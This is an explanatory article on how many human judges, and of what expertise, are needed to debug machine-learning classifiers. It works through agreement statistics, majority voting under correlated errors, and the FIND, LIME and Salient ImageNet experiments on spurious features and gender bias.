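# How many human judges, and how expert, model debugging needs

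## What human judges are asked, and how several judgements become one reliable one

Debugging a machine-learning model means finding out why it makes mistakes and changing it so that it makes fewer. In ordinary software a person wrote the faulty rule, but a model learns it from its training data, often as a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. A well-known example is 20Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion messages that researchers use to train topic classifiers. Some people who posted had habits of punctuation, so a classifier can learn to recognise a topic partly from those habits. A person who sees what the classifier relies on can often spot this, but test scores on more messages from the same collection will not reveal it.

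Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed fifteen studies in which people helped debug language-processing models, and described them all using the same three steps. First, a person sees something about the model, such as the words that weighed most in a prediction. The person then gives a judgement on it. Finally, the developers use that judgement to adjust the model's parameters, correct its training data or steer a new round of training. In an early case from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform that pays laypeople per task, which words had counted most in ten predictions of a 20Newsgroups classifier. The workers marked the words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training texts and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of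 three rounds.

Most judgements of this sort concern either a feature or a single output. A feature is a pattern that the model has learned to detect, and judges decide whether it belongs to the task. A core feature belongs to the thing that the model has to recognise, while a spurious feature only tends to occur alongside it, as the punctuation did. FIND, a method that Lertvittayakumjorn and two colleagues published in 2020, switches off the features that people judge not to belong. For a single output, judges decide whether it is an error and, if so, of what kind. A mistake about a feature usually has wider effects, because switching off a core feature affects every input in which the pattern occurs, whereas a misjudged output spoils one training example or one test item.

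### What a judge has to know

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject. Any literate adult has enough to sort newsgroup messages by topic. For medical records, developers seldom know enough medicine, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out, so doctors have to do the judging. Tasks that belong to no particular profession can also be hard for laypeople, who are generally bad at telling who wrote a text or whether a review is deceptive, though both tasks seem to require only ordinary reading.

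Model expertise means knowing how the model works and what an explanation of it means. In one surveyed study, some participants could not see why the absence of a word should make a classifier more certain, and they coped better with rules and keywords than with similar examples from the training data. Laypeople also tend to comment on the few features that surprise them most, and they are poor at correcting numerical feature weights. These are good reasons to ask them for yes-or-no answers or ratings on a short scale.

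Judges also need to know the purpose of the repair. Punctuation habits are useful evidence if the newsgroup classifier will only ever sort messages from the same groups and the same authors, but the feature should be removed if the classifier has to sort texts from elsewhere. Neither a linguist nor a machine-learning engineer can tell which case applies by looking at the feature. Stating the purpose takes one sentence in the instructions, which costs far less than a doctor's time. If that sentence is missing or misleading, all the judges are likely to make the same mistake, and hiring more of them will not help.

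### Agreement and correctness

Different people give different answers about the same feature, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise developers to rely on collective feedback over one person's. The usual first check is to see how often two judges agree. Raw agreement flatters them whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that judges A and B each sort 30 features:

| | B: relevant | B: irrelevant | Total |
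|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| A: irrelevant | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 6 | 30 |

They agree on 24 features out of 30, a rate of 0.80. But each of them answers "relevant" 80% of the time, and two people who gave answers in those proportions without looking at the features would agree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining distance to full agreement that the judges actually covered. With p_o for observed and p_e for chance agreement,

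$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both judges had called half of the features relevant, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. With many categories, judges agree less often by chance, so kappa is closer to the raw percentage of agreement. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting systems that let a language model look up documents, 32 trained annotators coded papers in pairs. They agreed on the main field in 89.83% of cases, which gave a kappa of 0.867.

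Kappa measures agreement between judges, not accuracy. Two judges who misread the instructions in the same way can reach a kappa of 1 and be wrong on every item. Useful judges can also have a low kappa, which matters more for crowds. If half the features in a set are relevant, and two judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they agree in 58% of cases (both right in 49%, both wrong in 9%) and their kappa is 0.16. Anyone who looked only at kappa would probably discard the data, even though taking a vote among such judges works well.

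### Majority votes

The arithmetic of voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Let k judges, an odd number, answer a yes-or-no question, each of them right with probability p and none influenced by the others. The probability that one particular group of i judges is right and the rest are wrong is p to the power i times (1 − p) to the power k − i. The majority is right whenever i is more than half of k, so the total runs over all such groups:

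$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{k-i}$$

If three independent judges are each right with probability p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. The probabilities for other cases are below.

| Accuracy of each judge | Three judges | Five judges | Nine judges |
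|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if p, the chance that a single judge is right, is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as judges are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If p is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single judge, as the first row shows. A spurious feature that looks plausible can fool most people, so p may be below one half for that feature even when the same people are right about 70% of all features.

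If people who are 70% accurate judge 30 features, one judge per feature gives about 9 wrong decisions, five give about 5, and nine give about 3. These take 30, 150 and 270 judgements, so the first 120 extra judgements remove about four errors and the next 120 remove about two. Using more accurate judges also reduces errors. Three people who are 80% accurate do about as well as nine who are 70% accurate, and so does one person who is 90% accurate. *More, better or different?* (2024) examines this trade-off between the size and competence of a jury, and reviews versions of the theorem that weigh jurors' salaries against the cost of wrong decisions. The same money could also buy judgements on more features. This choice arises wherever labels are cheap and imperfect, a situation that Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis examined in *Get Another Label?* (2008).

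The margin of a vote affects how likely the majority is to be right. If both answers are equally likely at the outset, and each judge is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin, whatever the number of votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers at p = 0.7. Their majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes, but 0.845 once the split is known to be 8 to 6. With five judges at the same p, a 3 to 2 decision is right with probability 0.70, the same as for a single judge, and a 5 to 0 decision with probability 0.99. Of the 30 features, about 13 would split 3 to 2, and those 13 would include 4 of the 5 wrong decisions.

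Close cases are therefore worth re-examining, commonly through adjudication, in which the judges settle their disagreements by discussion or somebody else rules on them. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a third reviewer decided whenever the first two disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, a third reviewer of the same quality produces exactly the same decisions as a three-person vote, with an average of 2.4 judgements per feature instead of 3. A third reviewer who knows more helps more. If two laypeople who are each right with probability 0.7 pass their disagreements to an expert who is right with probability 0.9, the share of right decisions is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.87. That is higher than for a vote of five laypeople, and the expert looks at only 13 features out of 30. About 4 errors remain, nearly 3 of them on features the expert never saw because both laypeople gave the same wrong answer.

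### Shared error

All of these figures assume that judges err independently. Real judges read the same instructions and make mistakes on the same hard items, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most of them share. Suppose that 3 of the 30 features are spurious but look relevant to almost everyone, so that each judge has only a 20% chance of getting them right, against about 76% for the other 27. The average is still 70%, but a majority vote of nine judges now gets about 4 features wrong instead of 3. Adding judges removes nearly all the errors on the 27 ordinary features but not on the three deceptive ones, where about 80 out of a hundred judges would vote the wrong way.

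A standard formula from survey statistics puts a number on the loss. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, with 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for mistakes on exactly the same items. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the derivation. The average of k votes has a variance made up of k single variances, each p(1 − p), and k(k − 1) covariances, each r times as large. Dividing the sum by k squared gives

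$$\operatorname{Var} = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

Independent judges would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. The correlated panel is therefore worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent judges. At r = 0.2 ten judges are worth 10/2.8, or 3.6. As k grows the value approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of judges is worth more than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns the effective number into an approximate accuracy by treating the tally as normally distributed. For ten judges at p = 0.7 and r = 0.2 the result is about 0.80, against 0.90 for ten independent ones: 6 wrong features out of 30, where the simple formula promised 3. The approximation is rough for so few votes, but the size of the loss is about right.

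How large r is in practice depends on who is judging. The most careful measurements concern automated judges, which are language models that judge in place of people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about how one sentence bears on another, each of which 100 people had also answered. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation of errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong in 9.1% of cases; if their errors had been independent, the rate would have been near 0.02%.

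Newer versions of the models in that panel have since come out, but a larger panel had the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kind of question and found them worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes by a similar measure. They also show that the effective number depends on the panel's purpose, since the same 32 models are worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when the aim is to reproduce the spread of human answers rather than pick the single right one. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers of speakers in council meetings, which were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate by majority vote. The paper attributes the result to weak positive correlation, but independent errors would have given about 94%, so the correlation seems stronger than the paper suggests.

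People did better in Kohli's data, where ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, corresponding to error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. It also takes the majority of the 100 annotators as the truth, so it misses any mistake that most of them make. Ten laypeople are probably worth fewer independent labels than this, and could be worth far fewer on a task where they lack the relevant knowledge.

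### Averaged ratings

When judges rate on a scale, developers usually take the mean instead of a vote. The starting point is then the reliability of a single judge, the expected correlation between two different people's ratings of the same items. For single-judge reliability ρ₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k ratings:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

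Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used this formula to decide how many crowd workers to hire for *PainterBench*, a benchmark of drawings by language models. In an earlier collection of 11,075 human drawings, a single creativity rating had a reliability of 0.39, and the formula predicts 0.84 with eight ratings per drawing. It can also be solved for k, the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability. Reaching 0.75 takes 7 raters if one rater's reliability is 0.30, 12 if it is 0.20 and 27 if it is 0.10. The researchers ran a pilot on 30 drawings and estimated one rater's reliability for creativity at 0.33. Because so small a sample left the estimate uncertain, they planned with 0.21 instead and hired 12 raters per drawing. The finished ratings reached a reliability of 0.80. A pilot like this costs little, and few other ways of choosing k are as well justified.

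Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers routinely report the wrong reliability figure. Many data sets contain only the averages of several ratings, but their makers publish the agreement between individual raters. Wong and Paritosh define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between the averaged ratings from two repetitions of the whole exercise. They tested it on WordSim-353, in which 13 people had rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.590, and the means of 13 ratings had 0.950. Two new rounds on Mechanical Turk gave 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the means. With only two ratings per pair, the Spearman–Brown formula predicted well how reliability rises with the number of raters. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on yes-or-no labels, so the reliability of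 those votes has to be measured by repeating the exercise, or by resampling from it when there are enough ratings per item.

The Spearman–Brown formula closely resembles the one for the effective number of judges, but correlation has opposite effects in the two. In Spearman–Brown, a high correlation between judges' ratings raises the reliability, on the assumption that the judges agree because they see real differences between the items. The effective number depends on the correlation between judges' errors, and it falls as that correlation rises. Ratings alone do not separate the two kinds of correlation. If all raters share a prejudice, their ratings correlate and the reliability goes up. A reliability of 0.95 therefore means that thirteen new people from the same pool would produce nearly the same averages, not that those averages are right.

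### Estimating each judge's error rates

Votes and plain means count every judge equally. If developers knew the probability p that each judge is correct, they could do better by weighting each vote by the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An expert who is right 90% of the time would get a weight of 2.20 and a layperson who is right 70% of the time a weight of 0.85, so one expert would outvote two laypeople but not three. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) derives the conditions under which a simple majority reaches the same decisions as this ideal rule.

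Developers seldom know these accuracies, because there is no answer key to check against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without one, using patient records as their example. Their model gives each judge a table of error rates, which records how often that judge answers "irrelevant" when the feature is relevant, and the reverse. The calculation can start with the majority votes as provisional answers and compare each judge with them to fill in the tables. It then uses the tables, the votes and the overall share of relevant features to calculate how likely each feature is to be relevant. These probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. A judge who calls everything relevant soon loses all influence, because that judge is equally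 likely to vote "relevant" for both kinds of feature. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when judges have different patterns of error, and describes an extension, GLAD, that also estimates how hard each item is.

The method needs enough answers from each judge to fill in the tables, and a crowd worker who sees ten features may not provide them. A more serious limit is that it assumes judges' errors are independent of one another given the true answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. The assumption failed in Kohli's panel of nine models, and the method scored 70.7% on the main set of questions, below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. On a set with only two possible answers it did slightly better than the majority, 89.5% against 88.7%. The method can do worse than a majority vote because,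 when most judges share an error, it treats their answer as the truth and lowers the reliability estimate of anyone who disagrees. A lone expert among laypeople with a common misconception can therefore be rated the least reliable judge in the group.

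## Features of text classifiers: ten crowd workers and one annotator

When a single judge disagrees with a crowd, a direct way to test who is right is to repair the model twice, once using the crowd's judgments and once using the single judge's, and compare the results. This is more direct than looking at the votes, which cannot settle the disagreement alone. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) ran this test for gender bias in text classifiers, with ten crowd workers and one annotator.

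Their classifiers were convolutional neural networks, a common design for the task at the time. Such a network slides small filters along a text. Each filter spans two, three or four consecutive words and reacts strongly to certain phrases, and the network keeps only its strongest reaction anywhere in the text. With ten filters of each length, every text becomes a list f of 30 numbers, one per feature. A last layer turns the list into class probabilities:

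$$\mathbf{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b})$$

The weights W show which class each feature supports. For every feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that set it off, with the strongest in the largest type. Judges said which class, if any, the phrases pointed to. If their answer did not match the class in W, the model was either relying on something irrelevant or using a relevant pattern for the wrong class. The researchers could then disable the feature with a mask Q, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as W:

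$$\mathbf{p} = \operatorname{softmax}((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b})$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the two tables are multiplied entry by entry, so a column of zeros in Q disconnects one feature from every class. Finally, the researchers froze the filters and retrained the last layer on the original data, so the repair can change how heavily the model weights the patterns it already detects but cannot add new ones. In a two-class task, the last layer has only 62 parameters, compared with 27,030 in the filters.

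Ten workers on Mechanical Turk answered each question, for a total of 300 judgements per classifier. For every task, the researchers trained and repaired three classifiers from different random starting points and averaged the results.

### Ranking features by crowd score

Before repairing anything, the researchers checked whether laypeople can judge features from word clouds. They trained classifiers on very little data, so that some features would be useful and others would reflect accidents of the training texts. They used 500 training texts for telling positive from negative Yelp restaurant reviews, and 100 for sorting Amazon product reviews into four categories.

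For each Yelp feature, workers chose one of five answers, from mostly positive to mostly negative. A feature scored 2 points if the answer fully matched how the model used the feature, −2 if the answer was the exact opposite, and 0 if the worker saw no sentiment in the phrases. The researchers ranked the 30 features by average score, split them into groups A, B and C of ten each, and disabled the groups one at a time and in pairs. They measured the effect in macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed texts and false alarms and weights every class equally.

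| Disabled groups | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| A (highest scores) | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| C (lowest scores) | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 |

On both tasks, disabling the ten highest-scoring features did the most damage and disabling the ten lowest did the least. On Yelp the classifiers improved slightly without group C, but the gain of 0.011 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.04 across the three runs. The test is also rather coarse, because it only shows that ten averaged answers put features in roughly the right third. It is less clear whether the answers are right about a particular feature, and a real repair depends on that.

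A relevant feature can still get a low score. One feature in group C averaged −0.7 because some workers read its phrases as positive, while the model used it as evidence of a negative review. If those workers were right, the feature's weights were wrong, and disabling the feature discarded a usable pattern along with the faulty weights.

The scores also depend on how well the word clouds describe the features. The researchers repeated the study with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and needed two word clouds for each feature. On Yelp, disabling group A now barely changed macro F1, from 0.799 to 0.798, while disabling group B lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the clouds misrepresented what these features do, which would have misled all ten workers in the same way. The features also overlapped considerably,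 since disabling two thirds of them lowered the network's score by less than 0.05.

### Gender bias under two instructions

For the bias experiment, the researchers used short biographies from which a classifier had to tell whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse. Because the two occupations differ in their share of men and women, classifiers learn to use gender as a clue and often misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. A second data set, which Waseem and Hovy collected from Twitter, contains texts labeled "abusive" or "not abusive". Classifiers trained on it tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive.

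The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates. On the biographies, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of surgeons whom the classifier takes for nurses. The false-positive gap adds up how far the rates for texts about men and about women lie from the overall rate:

$$\text{gap} = |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{male}}| + |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{female}}|$$

When the overall rate lies between the rates for men and women, the gap is the difference between those two rates. A gap of 0.250 then means that the classifier mistakes female surgeons for nurses 25 percentage points more often than male surgeons. The false-negative gap is the same measure for nurses whom the classifier mistakes for surgeons.

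Workers looked at each word cloud and chose one of the two classes or "it could be either". The researchers firmly instructed them not to treat gender words as a sign of either class. The researchers disabled a feature if the majority did not choose the class for which the model used it. This removed about 11 of the 30 features in the biography classifiers.

The researchers then found features whose word clouds mixed gender with occupation, in phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers had assigned these features to an occupation, so they stayed in the model. The researchers suspected that they carried bias and asked one annotator to review all the word clouds under a stricter rule, which was to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word.

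| | Features disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies: ten workers | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies: one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse data: original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse data: ten workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse data: one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

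On the biographies, both repairs reduced the bias, and each lowered macro F1 by less than 0.02. The crowd's vote removed about a third of the false-positive gap and over half of the false-negative gap, while the annotator removed about half of the false-positive gap and three quarters of the false-negative gap. The annotator disabled hardly more features than the crowd did, so the advantage must come mainly from which features were disabled.

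On the abuse data, the crowd's repair made the bias worse. The false-positive gap rose from 0.232 to 0.303, which the researchers had not expected, and the false-negative gap barely moved. The bias probably grew because workers kept features that link abuse to women, such as one for "these girls are terrible", and voted out others that had nothing to do with gender. Retraining the last layer could then give the remaining gendered features more weight.

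The annotator lowered both gaps on the abuse data but had to disable 18 features to do it, and the F1 for the abusive class fell from 0.682 to 0.614. It is also less certain that this repair reduced the bias, because the annotator's gaps were significantly smaller than both the original's and the crowd's on the biographies but not on the abuse data. The researchers also tested the abuse classifiers on Wikitoxic, a separate collection of Wikipedia comments. The crowd's repair increased the bias there too, while the annotator's reduced the false-negative gap and left the false-positive gap about the same.

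### Why the annotator did better

The judge and the instruction changed at the same time, so the table does not show that one careful judge is better than ten laypeople. The workers had to say which occupation a phrase pointed to, and "his surgical expertise" does point to a surgeon. Workers who said so answered the question they were given correctly, and an eleventh would probably have agreed. The warning about gender words did not help, because "surgical" was enough to reach that answer without "his".

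To separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the judge, the researchers would also have needed to have the ten workers apply the strict rule and the annotator answer the workers' question. If the workers had matched the annotator under the strict rule, the instruction would explain the original difference in results. If the annotator had done better than the workers on their question, the judge would explain some of it. Without those tests, the experiment doesn't show whether one expert is better or worse than ten laypeople.

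The paper doesn't describe the annotator's training, but the strict rule requires hardly any. To find test texts about men and women, the researchers had drawn up a list of gender words that includes "his", "she" and "girls". Those three words catch all four of the mixed phrases that the paper quotes. A short script that searched every word cloud for the listed words would probably have made most of the annotator's decisions.

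Writing the rule did require expertise. The researchers knew the purpose of the repair, looked at what the crowd had left in the model and saw that their own question had not served that purpose. They seem to have written the rule after seeing the crowd's results on the biographies, so the gain there is partly due to hindsight.

A knowledgeable judge might have helped more on the abuse data. The abusive class includes sexist texts, where gendered phrases can be core features, part of what makes the text abusive. The strict rule removes these phrases along with the spurious ones, which may explain much of the lost accuracy. Someone who knows how sexist abuse is usually worded could perhaps have told the two apart, but the researchers did not ask anyone to do this.

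### Whether fewer than ten would have been enough

The researchers also put every question to ten workers and never tried a smaller panel. On a yes-or-no question, ten independent judges are exactly as accurate as nine if a coin flip decides ties. Whether three or five would have been enough depends on how often the workers disagreed and which features they disagreed about.

The original votes could answer this. One would draw three of the ten votes for each feature at random, take the majority, build the mask, retrain the 62 parameters and measure the gaps, then repeat this many times. Retraining such a small layer takes little computing. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni released their code with the data sets, example notebooks and pages of word clouds, but they don't mention individual votes in the accompanying description. The repository's latest change was in November 2020, according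 to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories that last checked it in August 2023.

Collecting new votes seems to be the practical option. For one task, ten votes on each feature of three classifiers would require 900 short answers. The word clouds are public, and the researchers offer the original trained models on request. A new study could also give half of the workers the strict rule, which would settle the question about the instruction.

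### Features that fail on new texts

A majority vote worked well when the question put to workers matched the aim of the repair. In their last experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers to tell Christian from atheist messages in 20Newsgroups, then tested them on web pages about the two subjects. The classifiers had learned to treat the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg, as evidence of atheism. Laypeople can see as well as anyone that these names are unrelated to religion.

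The workers voted out 14.33 of the 30 features on average. Macro F1 on the web pages rose from 0.731 to 0.799. F1 for atheist pages rose by about 0.15, from 0.567. On further newsgroup messages, macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 because the names help classify those messages. A developer who tested only on messages from the same collection would have concluded that the crowd had damaged the model.

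The gains were much smaller where the training data had no such obvious flaw. For classifiers of clothing reviews, the researchers disabled six features based on the crowd's answers. One detected phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in favourable reviews but are not praise. Macro F1 then rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products. Both gains were statistically significant, but few developers would pay for 300 judgements per classifier to get them.

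### Single workers without a vote

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports a word-deletion experiment on the same two newsgroup topics, but without voting. The researchers used LIME to find the words that matter in a prediction. LIME makes many copies of a text with some words left out, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights estimate how much each word affected the prediction.

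The classifier was right on 94.0% of the held-out newsgroup messages but only 57.3% of a balanced set of web pages about Christianity and atheism, where guessing would give 50%. One reason was the word "Posting", which appeared in the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Each worker judged ten important words in each of ten messages. In the first round, the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each of ten workers, leaving out the words that worker had deleted. Five new workers then judged each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250. Each final classifier therefore depended on three people who worked one after another, and their judgments were never put to a vote.

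As the classifiers improved, those that started with different workers also became closer in accuracy. A worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so a finished classifier took just under 11 minutes of human time. For comparison, a version trained on data that the researchers had cleaned by hand classified 69.0% of the web pages correctly.

Voting would probably have changed little here. In the better of two versions of the experiment, each chain of three workers deleted 200 words on average. All of the workers had marked 68 of these words, and at least half had marked 174, so a majority vote would have confirmed 87% of the deletions. The workers could still have shared a mistake, but the classifiers improved on web pages that the workers did not know existed, so most of the deletions were probably sound.

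The design also limits the harm from individual mistakes. Deleting one harmless word has little effect when the classifier uses the whole vocabulary, whereas disabling one feature in FIND removes a thirtieth of what the last layer receives. If a worker overlooks a spurious word, the next worker can still find it, as long as it still matters after retraining. Wrong deletions are more serious, because later workers see only the remaining words and cannot restore any.

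These results do not mean that a single judge would have been enough for FIND. Ribeiro et al. left the message headers in the data, and an error like "Posting" is obvious to almost anyone, while Lertvittayakumjorn et al. removed headers and footers before training. The two papers also used different classifiers and scores, so their gains on the web pages are not comparable.

The workers' results also depended on which messages they saw. When an algorithm chose messages that together covered many important words with little repetition, the chains of workers deleted 200 words, compared with 157 for randomly chosen messages, and produced better classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues found that trained people also depend on good explanations. The researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students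 who had all taken a machine-learning course. After the students saw explanations of the predictions, the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

### Combining conflicting feedback

In 2021, a year after FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advised preferring collective feedback. They base this on the general observation that people's feedback is often incomplete or wrong, and do not cite a test of one judge against several. Only three of the fifteen studies they reviewed used crowd workers, and they note that most researchers only compare a model before and after its repair. For crowds, they recommend several answers per question, required qualifications, a training phase, and some obvious questions to catch inattentive workers. These measures help against carelessness, which was not why some workers kept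 "his surgical expertise".

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni see two open problems: how to merge different people's answers about the same explanation into a reliable signal, and what to do when feedback contradicts the training examples. The abuse data adds another difficulty, because the votes produced a decision for every feature, yet the repaired model was more biased. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also suggest letting judges check and revise their feedback before it changes the model. In the bias experiment, that could have meant showing the workers which gendered features they had kept and asking again, which is close to what the researchers did with their one annotator.

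The same survey reports the criticism that the faults in such experiments are often too easy, because simple preprocessing, such as blanking out names or deleting punctuation, would remove many of them. This is true of the posters' names in 20Newsgroups and largely true of the gender words. Ten laypeople handled the names well, but this is weak evidence that laypeople could handle faults that no word list can describe.

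Larger models require many more judgements. BERT-base, a language model in wide use when FIND appeared, passes 768 features to its last layer, so ten workers per feature would mean 7,680 judgements instead of 300. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads, which are larger components of the model, instead of individual features. They also point out that one feature can detect both useful and harmful patterns, which leaves even an expert judge with no good answer if the only choices are to keep or disable the whole feature. They propose using the method with models whose features keep different patterns separate. SHIFT, a later method tested on the same biographies, is based on a similar idea.

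## Features of image classifiers: five crowd workers, or one researcher and a checker

In the biography experiment, a list of gender words could have replaced most of the human judging. No such list would work for photographs, because the spurious feature may be a bird feeder, a stretch of water or somebody's hands, and a person has to look at pictures to notice it. Two research groups have done this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, passes 2,048 features to its last layer. That makes over two million combinations of a class and a feature, so both groups first had to choose which ones to show to people. One group then relied on the votes of five crowd workers, and the other on one machine-learning researcher and a second person who checked the results.

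### Five workers per feature

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) began with 232 classes. They used a robust ResNet-50 (one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input) because people recognise the features of such models more easily. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average value by its weight for that class and kept the five features with the largest products.

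Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two panels for each feature. One gave the class's name, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs. The other showed the five images that activated the feature most strongly. Each image came with a heatmap marking in red the region the feature responded to, and an altered copy that amplified the feature. Workers said whether the red region lay on the main object, on a separate object or on the background, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The researchers coded the feature as spurious for that class if at least three of the five workers chose "separate object" or "background", and as core otherwise.

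The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes, bringing the totals to 5,000 pairs and 630 spurious ones. Workers have to judge a feature separately for each class because it can be core for some classes and spurious for others. For example, a feature that seems to detect mountains is core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski".

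The wording of the question mattered here as much as it did for the surgeons and nurses. In early trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without them. The researchers therefore changed the definition and asked whether the attribute was part of the object.

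The number of judgements in the first round is slightly unclear. Singla and Feizi report 205 workers with an average of 5.66 tasks each, which comes to one answer per feature instead of five. Their examples list five workers' reasons for a single feature, so the average probably counts features rather than answers. For the extension, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) report in *Spuriosity Rankings* that 137 workers did about 140 tasks each, which matches five answers for each of the 3,840 added pairs.

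Singla and Feizi published the anonymised results of their crowd study, so anyone could check whether five workers were necessary by repeating the count with three votes per feature. That makes the question easier to answer here than for FIND's ten-worker vote. Some of the votes were unnecessary, because a five-person majority is settled once three people agree. Stopping then would produce the same verdicts and, if workers are right 90% of the time and err independently, would take an average of 3.3 judgements per feature.

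### What the second crowd study checked

The workers had seen only five images per feature, but the researchers wanted to use the heatmaps on many more, as masks that separate the core regions of a photograph from the rest. They therefore ran a second crowd study on every pair in the full set. For each pair, they took the 260 training images in the class that had the highest values of the feature. They showed five workers the heatmaps for 15 of these images, including the five with the lowest values, and asked whether the heatmaps all picked out the same thing.

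A majority confirmed 96.5% of the core features and 86.8% of the spurious ones. These figures do not measure the accuracy of the first study, because the second group of workers judged only whether the heatmaps were consistent, not whether the feature belonged to the object. If the first group had mistaken a core feature for a spurious one, the second group could still have confirmed it, as long as the red region stayed on the same part of the object. A majority did not confirm 83 of the 630 spurious features, so the masks for those features may not mark the same thing from one image to the next.

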